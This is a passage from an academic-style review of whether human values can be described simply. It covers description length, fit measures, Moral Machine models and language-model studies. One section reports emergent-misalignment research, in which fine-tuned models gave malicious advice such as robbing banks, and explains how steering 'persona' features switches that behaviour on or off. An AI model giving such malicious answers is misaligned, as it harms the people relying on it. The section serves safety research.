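Miller also cites brain scans showing that genes affect the structure and connections of the cortex, which he thinks contradicts Pope and Turner's assumption that most brain circuits start out largely random. The objection is fair if Pope and Turner mean that genes leave the cortex unspecified. But genes could affect how quickly a region learns, or which regions exchange signals, without specifying a belief or a value. Turner also says that his argument about learned ideas doesn't require the whole cortex to start from scratch.

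Heritability, like factor analysis, describes only how people differ. A drive that everyone had at the same strength would have zero heritability, even if it were entirely genetic. The same limit applies to culture. If every pair of twins in a study grew up in a country that had long since abolished slavery, nearly all of them would condemn slavery, but the country's influence on that agreement would not show up in the study's estimates.

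## How to measure the simplicity and adequacy of a description

Schein and Gray trace morality to one concern, Curry traces it to seven kinds of cooperation, and Mikhail explains a large class of judgments with two rules. Heyes relies on a few general capacities, while Byrnes expects a full account of the innate drives to take thousands of lines of pseudocode. These numbers don't show which theory is simplest, because a concern, a capacity and a line of code can stand for very different amounts of information. The theories also rest on different assumptions. Applying Schein and Gray's theory requires knowing the local norms and what people believe about who can suffer, whereas Byrnes's code has to work before a child has learned anything.

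### Counting principles and parameters

Moral philosophers usually measure a theory's simplicity by counting its principles. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, calls a moral theory simple if it has few basic principles and uses few basic moral concepts. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are very simple by this standard, since each has a single principle. Scanlon's contractualism also has only one, but Zhao considers it less simple because it covers only what people owe to one another.

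Anyone can reduce the number of principles in a description by combining them. Ross's five duties become one principle if he says that an act is right when it strikes the best balance between them. Counting concepts as well makes this harder, but some concepts take far more explaining than others. For example, Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and a full account of "reasonably" might be longer than the rest of the theory.

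Counting a theory's parts can mislead even when the theory is mathematically precise. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two economic theories of how people value gambles, each with two adjustable numbers, or parameters. In expected utility theory, both parameters affect how quickly extra money loses its value, so they partly duplicate each other. In the dual theory, one parameter sets the shape and the other the height of a curve that relates real probabilities to the weight people give them, so the theory can fit many more patterns of choice. Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of answers from each theory. When the answers came from expected utility theory, two standard methods that penalise only the number of parameters identified it correctly in just 48 per cent of cases, while a method that measured flexibility directly did so in 99 per cent. Comparing six moral foundations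 with seven kinds of cooperation by number alone could be just as misleading.

### Changing the language

Kolmogorov complexity replaces such counts with bits, but the number of bits depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

This is because a computer that runs only A can run a program written in B if it first receives an interpreter, a program that translates B into A. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is. Bédard gives the example of LISP and Python, and regards the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings.

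A description of human values may be too short for the choice of description language to be ignored. A 10,000-bit interpreter for translating between languages hardly matters for a string of ten million bits, but it is longer than the 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) specification that Yudkowsky imagines. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this a fundamental problem for short sequences, since for any given sequence there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the estimates from "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Even a difference of a few hundred bits could change whether a 50-bit rule or a 300-bit rule counts as simpler.

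Suppose a language has a built-in command, FAIR, which takes a description of a situation and returns yes or no. The program "do what is FAIR" might take 20 bits. A Python programmer would have to write out what the command does, including whether fairness means equal shares or shares in proportion to work. If that took 5,000 bits, the first language would only have moved those bits from the program into the interpreter. Similarly, the English instruction "Treat people fairly" is short because the reader already knows a great deal about fairness.

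Researchers comparing theories of value should choose a description language before anyone writes the theories down, preferably one with no built-in moral words. Even then, small differences in description length would mean little. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that with small samples, the hypothesis that comes out best may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

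### Taking a model of the world as given

In a language with no built-in knowledge, a description of human values would also have to specify what a person is and what happens when somebody makes a promise. Much of that information isn't about values. Researchers can exclude it by supplying a world model w, which contains what a well-informed observer would know about physics, biology and so on, and measuring the conditional complexity of the values, K(v | w). This measure doesn't count the information needed to specify w. It can exceed K(v) by at most a small constant, because a program can output v without using w.

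It can be much smaller. If w contains a million concepts, picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. A description that used ten of them would need about 200 bits, plus instructions for combining them.

However, any world model that predicts people well must include what they call fair, because this affects what they do. So most of the moral content may already be in w. A small K(v | w) would show that human values are easy to point out to somebody who understands people, but K(v) could still be large. Two people who disagree about whether values are simple may just have different world models in mind, perhaps one that includes only physics and one that also includes psychology.

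### Limiting the computation

Kolmogorov complexity also does not count running time. Yudkowsky imagines a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, with perhaps 100 states. It picks out what humans value by re-running entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one that resembles humanity. If the machine uses two symbols, it has 200 instructions. Each takes about 8.7 bits to specify a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. The whole machine therefore takes about 1,730 bits, or 216 bytes, less than a quarter of Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte specification.

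If such a machine exists, K(v) is small. Yudkowsky rules it out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the minds it created. Such a program is also useless as an explanation, since nobody could run it to get its predictions.

One remedy, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed, is to add the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. This penalty is too mild here. If the machine ran for 10⁶⁰ steps, it would add only 199 bits. A firm limit of t steps works better:

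$$K^t(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}$$

At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 10⁶⁰ steps would take about 3 × 10³⁴ years, so any practical limit excludes the program.

How quickly a description must work depends on what it is supposed to explain. A person decides in a second or two whether a stranger may jump the queue, so a description of that person's thinking has to work quickly too. *Conceptual and Computational Intractability* argues that quick thinking requires a lot of stored information. A chess computer has to evaluate millions of positions to find a good move, whereas an expert seems to consider about fifty. Someone who searches so little cannot work out the regularities of chess from its rules, and must already know a great deal about the game. The paper concludes that human psychology is irreducibly complex.

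This is a good argument about an adult's quick judgments, but a short program could still have produced the stored knowledge slowly. The expert practised for years, and a child has a whole childhood to learn. So an account based on a few drives and a lifetime of learning could be short if it is allowed twenty years of a brain's activity, while an account of the same person's moral judgments could be very long if it is allowed only one second.

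### Trading length against fit

No short description is likely to reproduce everybody's judgments exactly, so researchers need a way to decide how much accuracy an extra bit of description should add. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs, and favors the rule with the smallest total. Cueva quotes the economist Christopher Sims's view that scientific advances compress data in this way. Kepler's laws compressed Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets, and Newton's law of gravity compressed them further.

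Suppose that people have made n yes-or-no judgments, and that a rule of ℓ bits gets a share e of them wrong. The total length is then about

$$L = \ell + nH(e)$$

where H(e) is the average cost per judgment of recording where the rule goes wrong. It follows the same formula as the cost of stating a society's answer to a yes-or-no question, so 10 per cent errors cost 0.47 bits per judgment, just as when nine societies in ten agree. The table compares two rules with a plain list of the answers.

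| Description | Bits for 1,000 judgments | Bits for 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, no rule | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50-bit rule, 10 per cent errors | 50 + 469 = 519 | 50 + 4,690 = 4,740 |
| 300-bit rule, 5 per cent errors | 300 + 286 = 586 | 300 + 2,864 = 3,164 |

The shorter rule is better for 1,000 judgments and the longer one for 10,000. The longer rule takes 250 more bits to state but saves about 0.18 bits on every judgment, so it becomes the better choice at around 1,370 judgments. A psychologist with a few dozen trolley problems should therefore use a shorter rule than somebody who wants to cover a lifetime of moral judgments. The judgments have to be about different cases, though. If ten people give identical answers to the same 1,000 questions, the last nine sets of answers add almost nothing to the total length.

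The total also gives an approximate upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute directly. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an object's complexity is at most the length of a program that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, plus a number of bits that increases with how improbable the program made the actual outcome. So the 50-bit rule would prove that the 1,000 judgments have a complexity of at most about 519 bits, though a much shorter program might exist.

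### Right answers for the right reasons

A rule can fit people's judgments and still be wrong about how people reach them. Chomsky distinguished three levels of adequacy for a grammar, and Mikhail applies them to morality. A theory is observationally adequate if it reproduces the judgments researchers have collected. It is descriptively adequate if it also identifies the principles people use, and explanatorily adequate if it shows how children acquire those principles from the evidence available to them. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* treats descriptive and explanatory adequacy as the two constraints on Mikhail's theory.

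A list of a thousand verdicts is observationally adequate, but it doesn't predict the next one. Several rules can also fit the same verdicts equally well. For example, most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a trolley, and Zhao lists four explanations that philosophers and lawyers have offered: the push uses the man as a means (Judith Thomson), initiates a harm (Philippa Foot), is a physical assault (Mikhail), or causes a harm more directly than it causes the good (Frances Kamm). To choose between them, researchers need cases where the rules give different verdicts.

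Mikhail and Nichols disagree mainly at the third level. They could accept the same rules and still dispute whether children inherit or learn them.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Even observational adequacy is hard to express as a single percentage. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out that accuracy alone can't show how good a theory is, because some variation in what people do is unpredictable from the features that researchers have measured. The paper measures how much of the predictable variation a theory captures:

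$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

Suppose a theory of moral judgment mispredicts 20 per cent of people's judgments, random guessing mispredicts 50 per cent, and no method could get below 15 per cent. The theory reduces the error by 30 percentage points out of a possible 35, so its completeness is 30/35, or 0.86. But if people call 80 per cent of the acts wrong, always answering "wrong" would also give an error of 20 per cent. With that as the baseline, the theory's completeness is zero. The lowest achievable error is also uncertain. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that researchers estimate it with a flexible machine-learning algorithm, so a better algorithm could lower the estimate.

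A theory may also be complete because it could fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested this for prospect theory, which holds that people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. They used data in which people had stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 25 gambles. Predicting that people would name a gamble's average payoff gave an error of 98.32. Prospect theory reduced this to 63.75, and the best achievable error was 61.87, so the theory's completeness was

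$$\frac{98.32 - 63.75}{98.32 - 61.87} = 0.95$$

The researchers then generated 100 random sets of answers that met only a few basic conditions, such as that a better chance of the larger prize never makes a gamble worth less. They adjusted prospect theory to fit each set as well as possible. Its error averaged 29 per cent of the baseline's, which gives it a restrictiveness of 0.29. It was therefore 71 per cent complete even on random answers. When they removed one of its three parameters, its completeness on real answers fell only to 0.91 while its restrictiveness rose to 0.49, so the parameter had mostly added flexibility.

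Researchers could fairly test the complaint that harm, cooperation and bargaining can stretch to fit any judgment by inventing random moral codes and letting a supporter of the harm theory decide who counts as a victim in each. If the theory fitted nearly all of them, its success with real judgments would be weak evidence for it. The theory would be much more restrictive if the supporter had to name the victims beforehand.

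Einsiedler (2026) takes a similar approach in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drawing each theory's parameters from values that earlier studies make plausible instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory then keeps 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility theory keeps 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion keeps only 3 per cent, so nearly all its apparent success came from the fitting.

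### Safety as a standard

In his article on complexity, Yudkowsky counts a description of values as adequate if a powerful machine that pursued it would achieve enough of the possible value. He mentions 90 per cent and even 20 per cent as possible thresholds. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If a description wildly overrates one option in a thousand and is right about the rest, a psychologist who tested it on random options would find it 99.9 per cent accurate. But a machine that used it to choose the best of a million options would probably pick one of the about a thousand options that the description overrates.

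How bad the result would be depends on how fragile human values are. A description could meet Yudkowsky's standard and still describe human psychology poorly, because it would not need to reproduce people's mistakes.

### Separating values from mistakes

People often fail to get what they want, so an observer has to decide which of their actions reflect their values and which are errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to decide this, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. They explain the person's behaviour, π, as the result of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An explanation is compatible with the behaviour if p(R)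 = π.

Suppose a man loses most of his chess games. He may want to win and be bad at it, or he may want to lose and be good at losing. Both explanations predict the same moves. In general, if (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. Reversing both parts takes only a few more bits, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Yet if the person wanted R, a machine that adopted −R as its goal would work against everything they wanted.

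Two other explanations are at least as simple. One is that the person wants nothing and merely follows fixed habits, and the other is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Since any compatible explanation must contain enough information to produce that behaviour, none can be much shorter:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

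Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that any sensible explanation is longer than these two. They cite anchoring experiments in which people looked at the last digits of their social security number, which were irrelevant, and offered more for goods if those digits were high. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each offer was a mistake. An explanation in which everybody wanted to pay exactly what they offered doesn't need these details.

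The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, because the sensible explanation is the shortest in at least one language. It also concerns only behaviour. Brain scans might locate the signals that reward a gambler for playing on, but someone would still have to decide whether he values gambling or would be glad to lose the habit. Asking him is of limited help, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

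Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need normative assumptions (about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational). People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is making a mistake. The assumptions might not take long to state. Choosing between R and −R takes a single bit, and "people generally dislike pain" would often be enough to settle it. Working out how much of an offer for chocolate was a mistake would take many more bits.

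### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories, and Zhao asks whether moral philosophers are entitled to do the same. In his first example, two students hand in identical essays. They probably worked together, because they are extremely unlikely to have written the same words independently. The explanation with a single cause is simpler, but we should believe it because it makes the evidence much more probable.

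Zhao applies the same reasoning to ethics. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, each either permissible or wrong, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If the ten are unrelated, the actual pattern had a 1 in 1,024 chance. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there were twenty candidate features, the chance was 1 in 20. The evidence then favours the single feature by about 51 to 1. Even someone who had considered pluralism ten times as likely should now prefer the simpler theory by about 5 to 1.

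A simple theory usually conflicts with some of our judgments, and how much this counts against it depends on how reliable those judgments are. If each of ten judgments has a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken and the simple theory contradicts one of them, the odds in its favour fall to about 2 to 1. If it contradicts two, the odds are more than 4 to 1 against it. Zhao thinks this explains why Ross, who considered the basic duties self-evident, kept several of them, while Michael Huemer, who thinks many moral intuitions come from bias, is more willing to overrule common opinion.

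The calculation is unfair to pluralists, however, because it treats every pattern as equally likely. Ross would never have thought there was only an even chance that injuring people was wrong. Philosophers also tend to propose a feature such as suffering because they have already noticed it fits many of their judgments, so its success is less impressive than if they had picked it from the twenty at random.

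The argument also assumes that there are moral facts. A philosopher who denies this needs another reason to prefer a simple morality. One possible reason is that drawing distinctions without a deeper justification is unfair. Shelly Kagan gives the example of a slaveholder whose intuitions about whom to help depend on skin colour. Zhao replies that most people accept many distinctions they can't justify further, and that not all of these seem arbitrary.

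Convenience seems a weak reason to want a simple description, because people already handle most everyday moral questions quickly and without effort. The principle of utility takes one line to state, but applying it to a single decision can mean working out the consequences of every available act.

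## How well short models predict moral judgments, and what language models show

If a short rule lies behind people's moral judgments, it should predict them. One very large test of this used the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should kill. Players in more than 200 countries have made about forty million choices. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed the 12.5 million choices in which an empty car had to hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other. The game has twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats.

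### Twenty-eight numbers

The researchers' basic model gives each character a value and adds up the values on each side. The probability that a player saves the left side is then

$$P = \frac{e^{v_L}}{e^{v_L} + e^{v_R}}$$

where v_L and v_R are the two totals. If a woman is worth 1 and a cat 0.2, the model expects 69 per cent of players to save the woman. A more elaborate version subtracts something from a side if the car has to swerve to save it, or if the pedestrians there are crossing illegally. To estimate how well any model could do, the researchers also trained a neural network on the same facts without telling it which ones mattered. They fitted every model to 80 per cent of the choices and tested it on the rest.

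In the table below, completeness counts random guessing as 0 and the network as 1. The numbers of adjustable values are approximate.

| Model | Adjustable values | Correct predictions (per cent) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All characters count equally | 1 | 57.1 | 0.26 |
| People and animals count differently | 2 | 63.0 | 0.47 |
| Each kind of character has its own value | 20 | 73.2 | 0.85 |
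| The same, with penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 22 | 76.3 | 0.96 |
| The same, with six more features | 28 | 77.1 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 3,500 | 77.4 | 1.00 |

To improve the 22-value model, Agrawal and his colleagues looked for dilemmas in which the network did much better. In one, players could save either a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally or a cat that was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to save the woman. The model subtracted penalties for the illegal crossing and the swerve, and predicted that 41 per cent would save her. The network predicted 80 per cent, and the true figure was 78. Players evidently cared much less about traffic law when the choice was between a human and an animal, or when the two sides differed mainly in age.

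Humans against animals and old against young were two of six contrasts the game's designers used to build the dilemmas. The other four were more against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, and high against low status. The researchers then added a feature for each of the six. The designers hadn't told the players about the contrasts, so the players seem to have noticed at least some of them for themselves. But some of the final model's success may come from describing how the game works rather than how people think about right and wrong.

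The 28-value model is still far shorter than the network. If each adjustable value takes ten bits, the model needs 280 bits and the network needs about 35,000. The network's extra accuracy saves only about 0.005 bits per choice, so its total description, counting both the network and the choices, becomes shorter only after six or seven million choices. This figure is rough because it depends on a small difference between two rounded percentages. Both models leave around three quarters of a bit of each choice unexplained, presumably in large part because players disagree. If 78 per cent of players save the woman, no model that uses only the dilemma can correctly predict the choices of more than 78 per cent of them.

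### Beyond traffic

Traffic dilemmas are a narrow sample of moral life. Forty-two facts describe each one completely, and every outcome involves certain death. Nobody has made a promise or given consent, and none of the pedestrians is related to the player. The designers also chose in advance which facts could matter. Someone judging whether Hank may paint his neighbour's house has to pick out the relevant facts from everything that is true of the situation, and McDowell would say that most of the moral skill lies in picking them out.

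Some evidence suggests a simple pattern in a wider set of cases. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues asked people which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of different moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's answers were transitive, meaning that someone who thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, also thinks cruelty is worse than disrespect. With seven kinds of wrong, listing a verdict on each of the 21 pairs takes 21 bits, whereas a ranking takes 12.3. The ranking saves few bits, and a ranking of kinds can't explain why treason seems worse than a slap.

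Language models can answer almost any moral question that people can put into words. They cover a much wider range of questions than either of these studies, but they are very long models.

### Faces and values

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace uses machine learning to argue against Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, particularly his example of a mind that lacks only boredom. One could call faces fragile too, she says, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and Grace thinks an adult who forgets boredom when trying to write down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake. She adds that people's values differ, so a machine's slightly wrong values might be no further from yours than your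 neighbour's are.

Critics answer that typical faces are the wrong comparison, because a machine that pursues values will look for the outcome with the highest score, which may be one it has overrated. People are also much better at spotting a bad face than a bad future. These are good objections to relying on learned values for safety, but Grace is probably right that learning from examples rarely leaves out a whole component the way writing a list does.

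In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was close to being a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. He recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected such a function to be hard to specify. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and anyone could describe an outcome to it and read its judgment.

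The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim's hopes perfectly without caring about them. Barnett agrees and says he has addressed only the problem of specifying values, not the problem of making a machine pursue them. Other critics think he has chosen the wrong target, because the answers people give today may differ from what they would value after long reflection.

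How long a description of human values must be doesn't depend on whether a machine cares about them. Barnett's argument is relevant to description length only if learning something from data shows that the thing learned is simple.

### Learnable and short

Learning something from a large amount of data doesn't show that the thing is simple, because a network could also learn a telephone directory if it saw it often enough. Yudkowsky's thesis also leaves out machines that learn values from labelled examples. Barnett himself thinks the complexity of value shows little more than that programmers can't write out human values, so machines have to learn them.

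A trained network sets an upper limit on description length. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes. If it reproduces people's judgments well enough, then K(v) for those judgments is at most about 8 gigabytes. This is more than ten times the size of the genome, but the network can produce a judgment given only the question, without the body and upbringing that the genome needs to produce any values. Most of the 8 gigabytes must encode other things, such as French grammar and the boiling point of water, and it might be possible to remove nearly all of the data without changing the moral judgments.

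Values are easier to learn from few examples if some of them follow from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that they do. For example, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never met the cousin, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome o as

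$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and the impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ. If having the flu is worth −100, and a vaccine reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, then being vaccinated is worth 6, even to somebody who hates needles.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. The argument works well for vaccines and scorpions, but Frankena's list contains only things that people might want for their own sake, so each may still need its own r(o). The formula also takes as given all of a person's beliefs about causes and effects. De Font-Reaulx doubts that purely statistical methods can predict values in unprecedented situations, where there are no earlier cases to learn from. Language models reduce this worry because they can learn from the reasons people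 give in their writing as well as from their verdicts.

### Emergent misalignment

Some researchers think that a language model's internal workings are better evidence of how simply human values can be described than the model's size is. While a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Researchers can strengthen or remove patterns in these numbers, called directions, and a few directions seem to have a large influence on whether a model behaves well.

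The evidence comes mainly from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the author's intentions, as well as on the code.

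Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice has the same effect. They trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When it was then asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code was enough to undo nearly all the damage.

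*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four openly available models. Training on bad advice about medicine, law and security raised the rate of misaligned answers from almost nothing to between 17 and 35 per cent. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62 per cent without any harmful training. In the other three models, randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

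Nadaf's experiments suggest that the directions exist before harmful training begins. Nadaf gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model identical answers after introductions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then used the differences in its internal activity to extract four directions for each of four unrelated subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Removing the shared directions throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad effect can be prevented on its own.

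### A direction for elephants

Some people infer from these results that human values have few dimensions, which would fit the argument that human motivation passes through a bottleneck. They reason that if a handful of directions determine whether a model writes faulty code, gives dangerous medical advice and praises dictators, its whole representation of morality may have very few dimensions. They also hope the effect works in reverse, so that training a model to be good in a few respects makes it good in many.

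Others reply that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet a single number could not explain elephants to an alien. The number would show how strongly something resembled an elephant, but only to someone who already knew what elephants were. Likewise, the network's other parameters determine what its direction for goodness means.

The sizes support this reply. Each direction in Nadaf's model consists of 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. That is already ten times the size of the specification Yudkowsky imagined, and a direction has no meaning without the rest of the network, which takes up about 28 gigabytes at the same precision.

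The first group can still make a weaker claim, that morality is easy to locate inside a network that has already learned about people. Nadaf needed very little information to find the directions, only a dozen pairs of descriptions of a reckless and a cautious speaker. In the notation for world models, this suggests that K(v | w) may be small when w is a language model, but it provides almost no evidence about K(v). The contrast between reckless and cautious people also covers only part of what anyone values.

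It is also doubtful that the directions represent morality as a whole. A single direction could disrupt many separate values, just as the main switch in a house turns off the lights, the fridge and the heating. When Vetter and colleagues looked for web pages that activated the harmful features, they found stories about villains and domination. Villains in stories tend to combine lying, stealing and seeking power, so a model could learn to associate these vices even if they often occur separately in real people.

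The misbehaviour isn't uniform either. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did lead to factual errors. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and reduced its honesty score from 56 to 46 per cent. Strengthening a direction for honesty raised the honesty score to at least 74 per cent, well above its original level, but about a fifth or more of the model's answers were still misaligned. This suggests that honesty and good behaviour aren't the same dimension.

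Some defenders of the low-dimensional view accept that a direction depends on the rest of the network. They suspect that a general direction for goodness is the first of several, and that perhaps fewer than ten would explain most of the variation in how people judge acts. This is a reasonable guess, but even ten dimensions could need a very long description if one of them were "how a good friend would behave".

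### Several moral directions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 14 language models for internal representations of the five original moral foundations. To find a direction for care, for instance, they took a model's average internal activity on short stories about violations of care and subtracted its average on stories about other violations. The directions also distinguished between Reddit posts that people had labelled with different foundations. Strengthening a direction shifted the models' moral answers predictably. The researchers see this as support for pluralism over the view that harm is the only moral concern.

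Their method of comparing foundations makes this conclusion too strong. Suppose that the average activity for foundation k is h + fₖ, where h represents harm in general and fₖ is whatever is distinctive about that foundation. Subtracting the average for the other foundations gives

$$(h + f_k) - (h + \bar{f}) = f_k - \bar{f}$$

where f̄ is the average of the other distinctive parts. The shared part, h, cancels out however large it is. Yu and colleagues also compared each foundation with breaches of mere convention, which should leave h in place if such breaches involve little harm. To test Schein and Gray's theory, one would want to know how much of those directions is the same for all five foundations.

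Even clearly separate directions wouldn't refute the harm theory. Schein and Gray claim that people condemn both a traitor and a thief because they see a victim, and people can do that while still telling the two apart. Researchers who look for what different kinds of wrongdoing have in common find a few shared directions, while those who look for differences find five. Because the number of directions depends heavily on the question, we can't use it to determine how many basic moral concerns people have.

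### Rankings that depend on the order

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five language models rank moral concerns as consistently as people seem to. They chose stories about seven kinds of violation, grouped into six sets by severity, and asked each model which of two violations was worse. They repeated every question with the options reversed, which gave 60 sets of answers.

The models' preferred answers formed a consistent ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, far more often than chance, since 21 coin tosses would produce a ranking only about once in 400 tries. But the models favoured every preferred answer with at least 90 per cent probability in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases, and in one case it almost reversed the ranking. A bias towards whichever option came first could produce such a reversal. If the kinds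 of violation always appeared in the same sequence, that bias alone would create a perfect ranking.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for at least three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers therefore call it an artefact. That may be too harsh, because averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel a bias towards the first option, and might reveal a weak but real preference. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which could have made them less consistent.

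The result is also a reason to be careful with studies of people, because psychologists often average over many participants and stories. A short description may fit that average well without fitting any individual. For example, a ranking of seven concerns could describe the average judgment even if hardly anyone ranks them that way.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A language model could also match people's verdicts while differing from them about why an act is good or bad. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with people who had read about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across these four versions, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character closely followed those of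 the first human sample, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. (With only four averages to compare, high correlations are easier to get than they sound.)

People thought better of the doctor for reporting the fraud, but reporting hardly changed their average rating of how much the doctor wanted to help others. It raised every model's rating of this motive, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected the doctor of more hostility towards colleagues after a report, while the models' ratings of hostility showed little or no consistent change. The models' ratings don't seem to reflect people's mixed feelings about whistleblowers.

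In Chomsky's terms, the models come fairly close to observational adequacy here, but their answers are poor evidence for descriptive adequacy. This limits how far researchers can use them in place of human participants. Researchers can use a language model to find out which verdicts are common in what people write, and to look for features of a case that a short theory has missed, as the neural network helped to do for the Moral Machine. But if a psychologist wanted to know whether people condemn an act because they see a victim in it, a model might give the same verdict as people while naming a different victim from the one they see.

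## How much moral content is built in and how much is cultural

Theories of the generator differ on how much of morality is innate. Mikhail thinks some rules about intended harm are innate, and Haidt and Graham think people inherit a readiness for five or six particular concerns. Heyes thinks children inherit a sensitivity to social rewards and a few general abilities, and build their explicit moral thinking from what other people teach them. The more morality is innate, the more moral preferences babies should show before they have had time to learn them, and the less adults' judgments should vary with upbringing, society and century.

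Both predictions have exceptions. Beards are innate but appear late, and babies start learning the sounds of their language in the womb. Every society has containers for water because everyone needs to carry water, not because people inherit a design for them. Some kinds of evidence also don't separate what is built in from what is cultural. Twin studies compare people who mostly share a society, and the children who outdid chimpanzees at sharing had already had at least two years of upbringing.

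### Babies, helpers and hinderers

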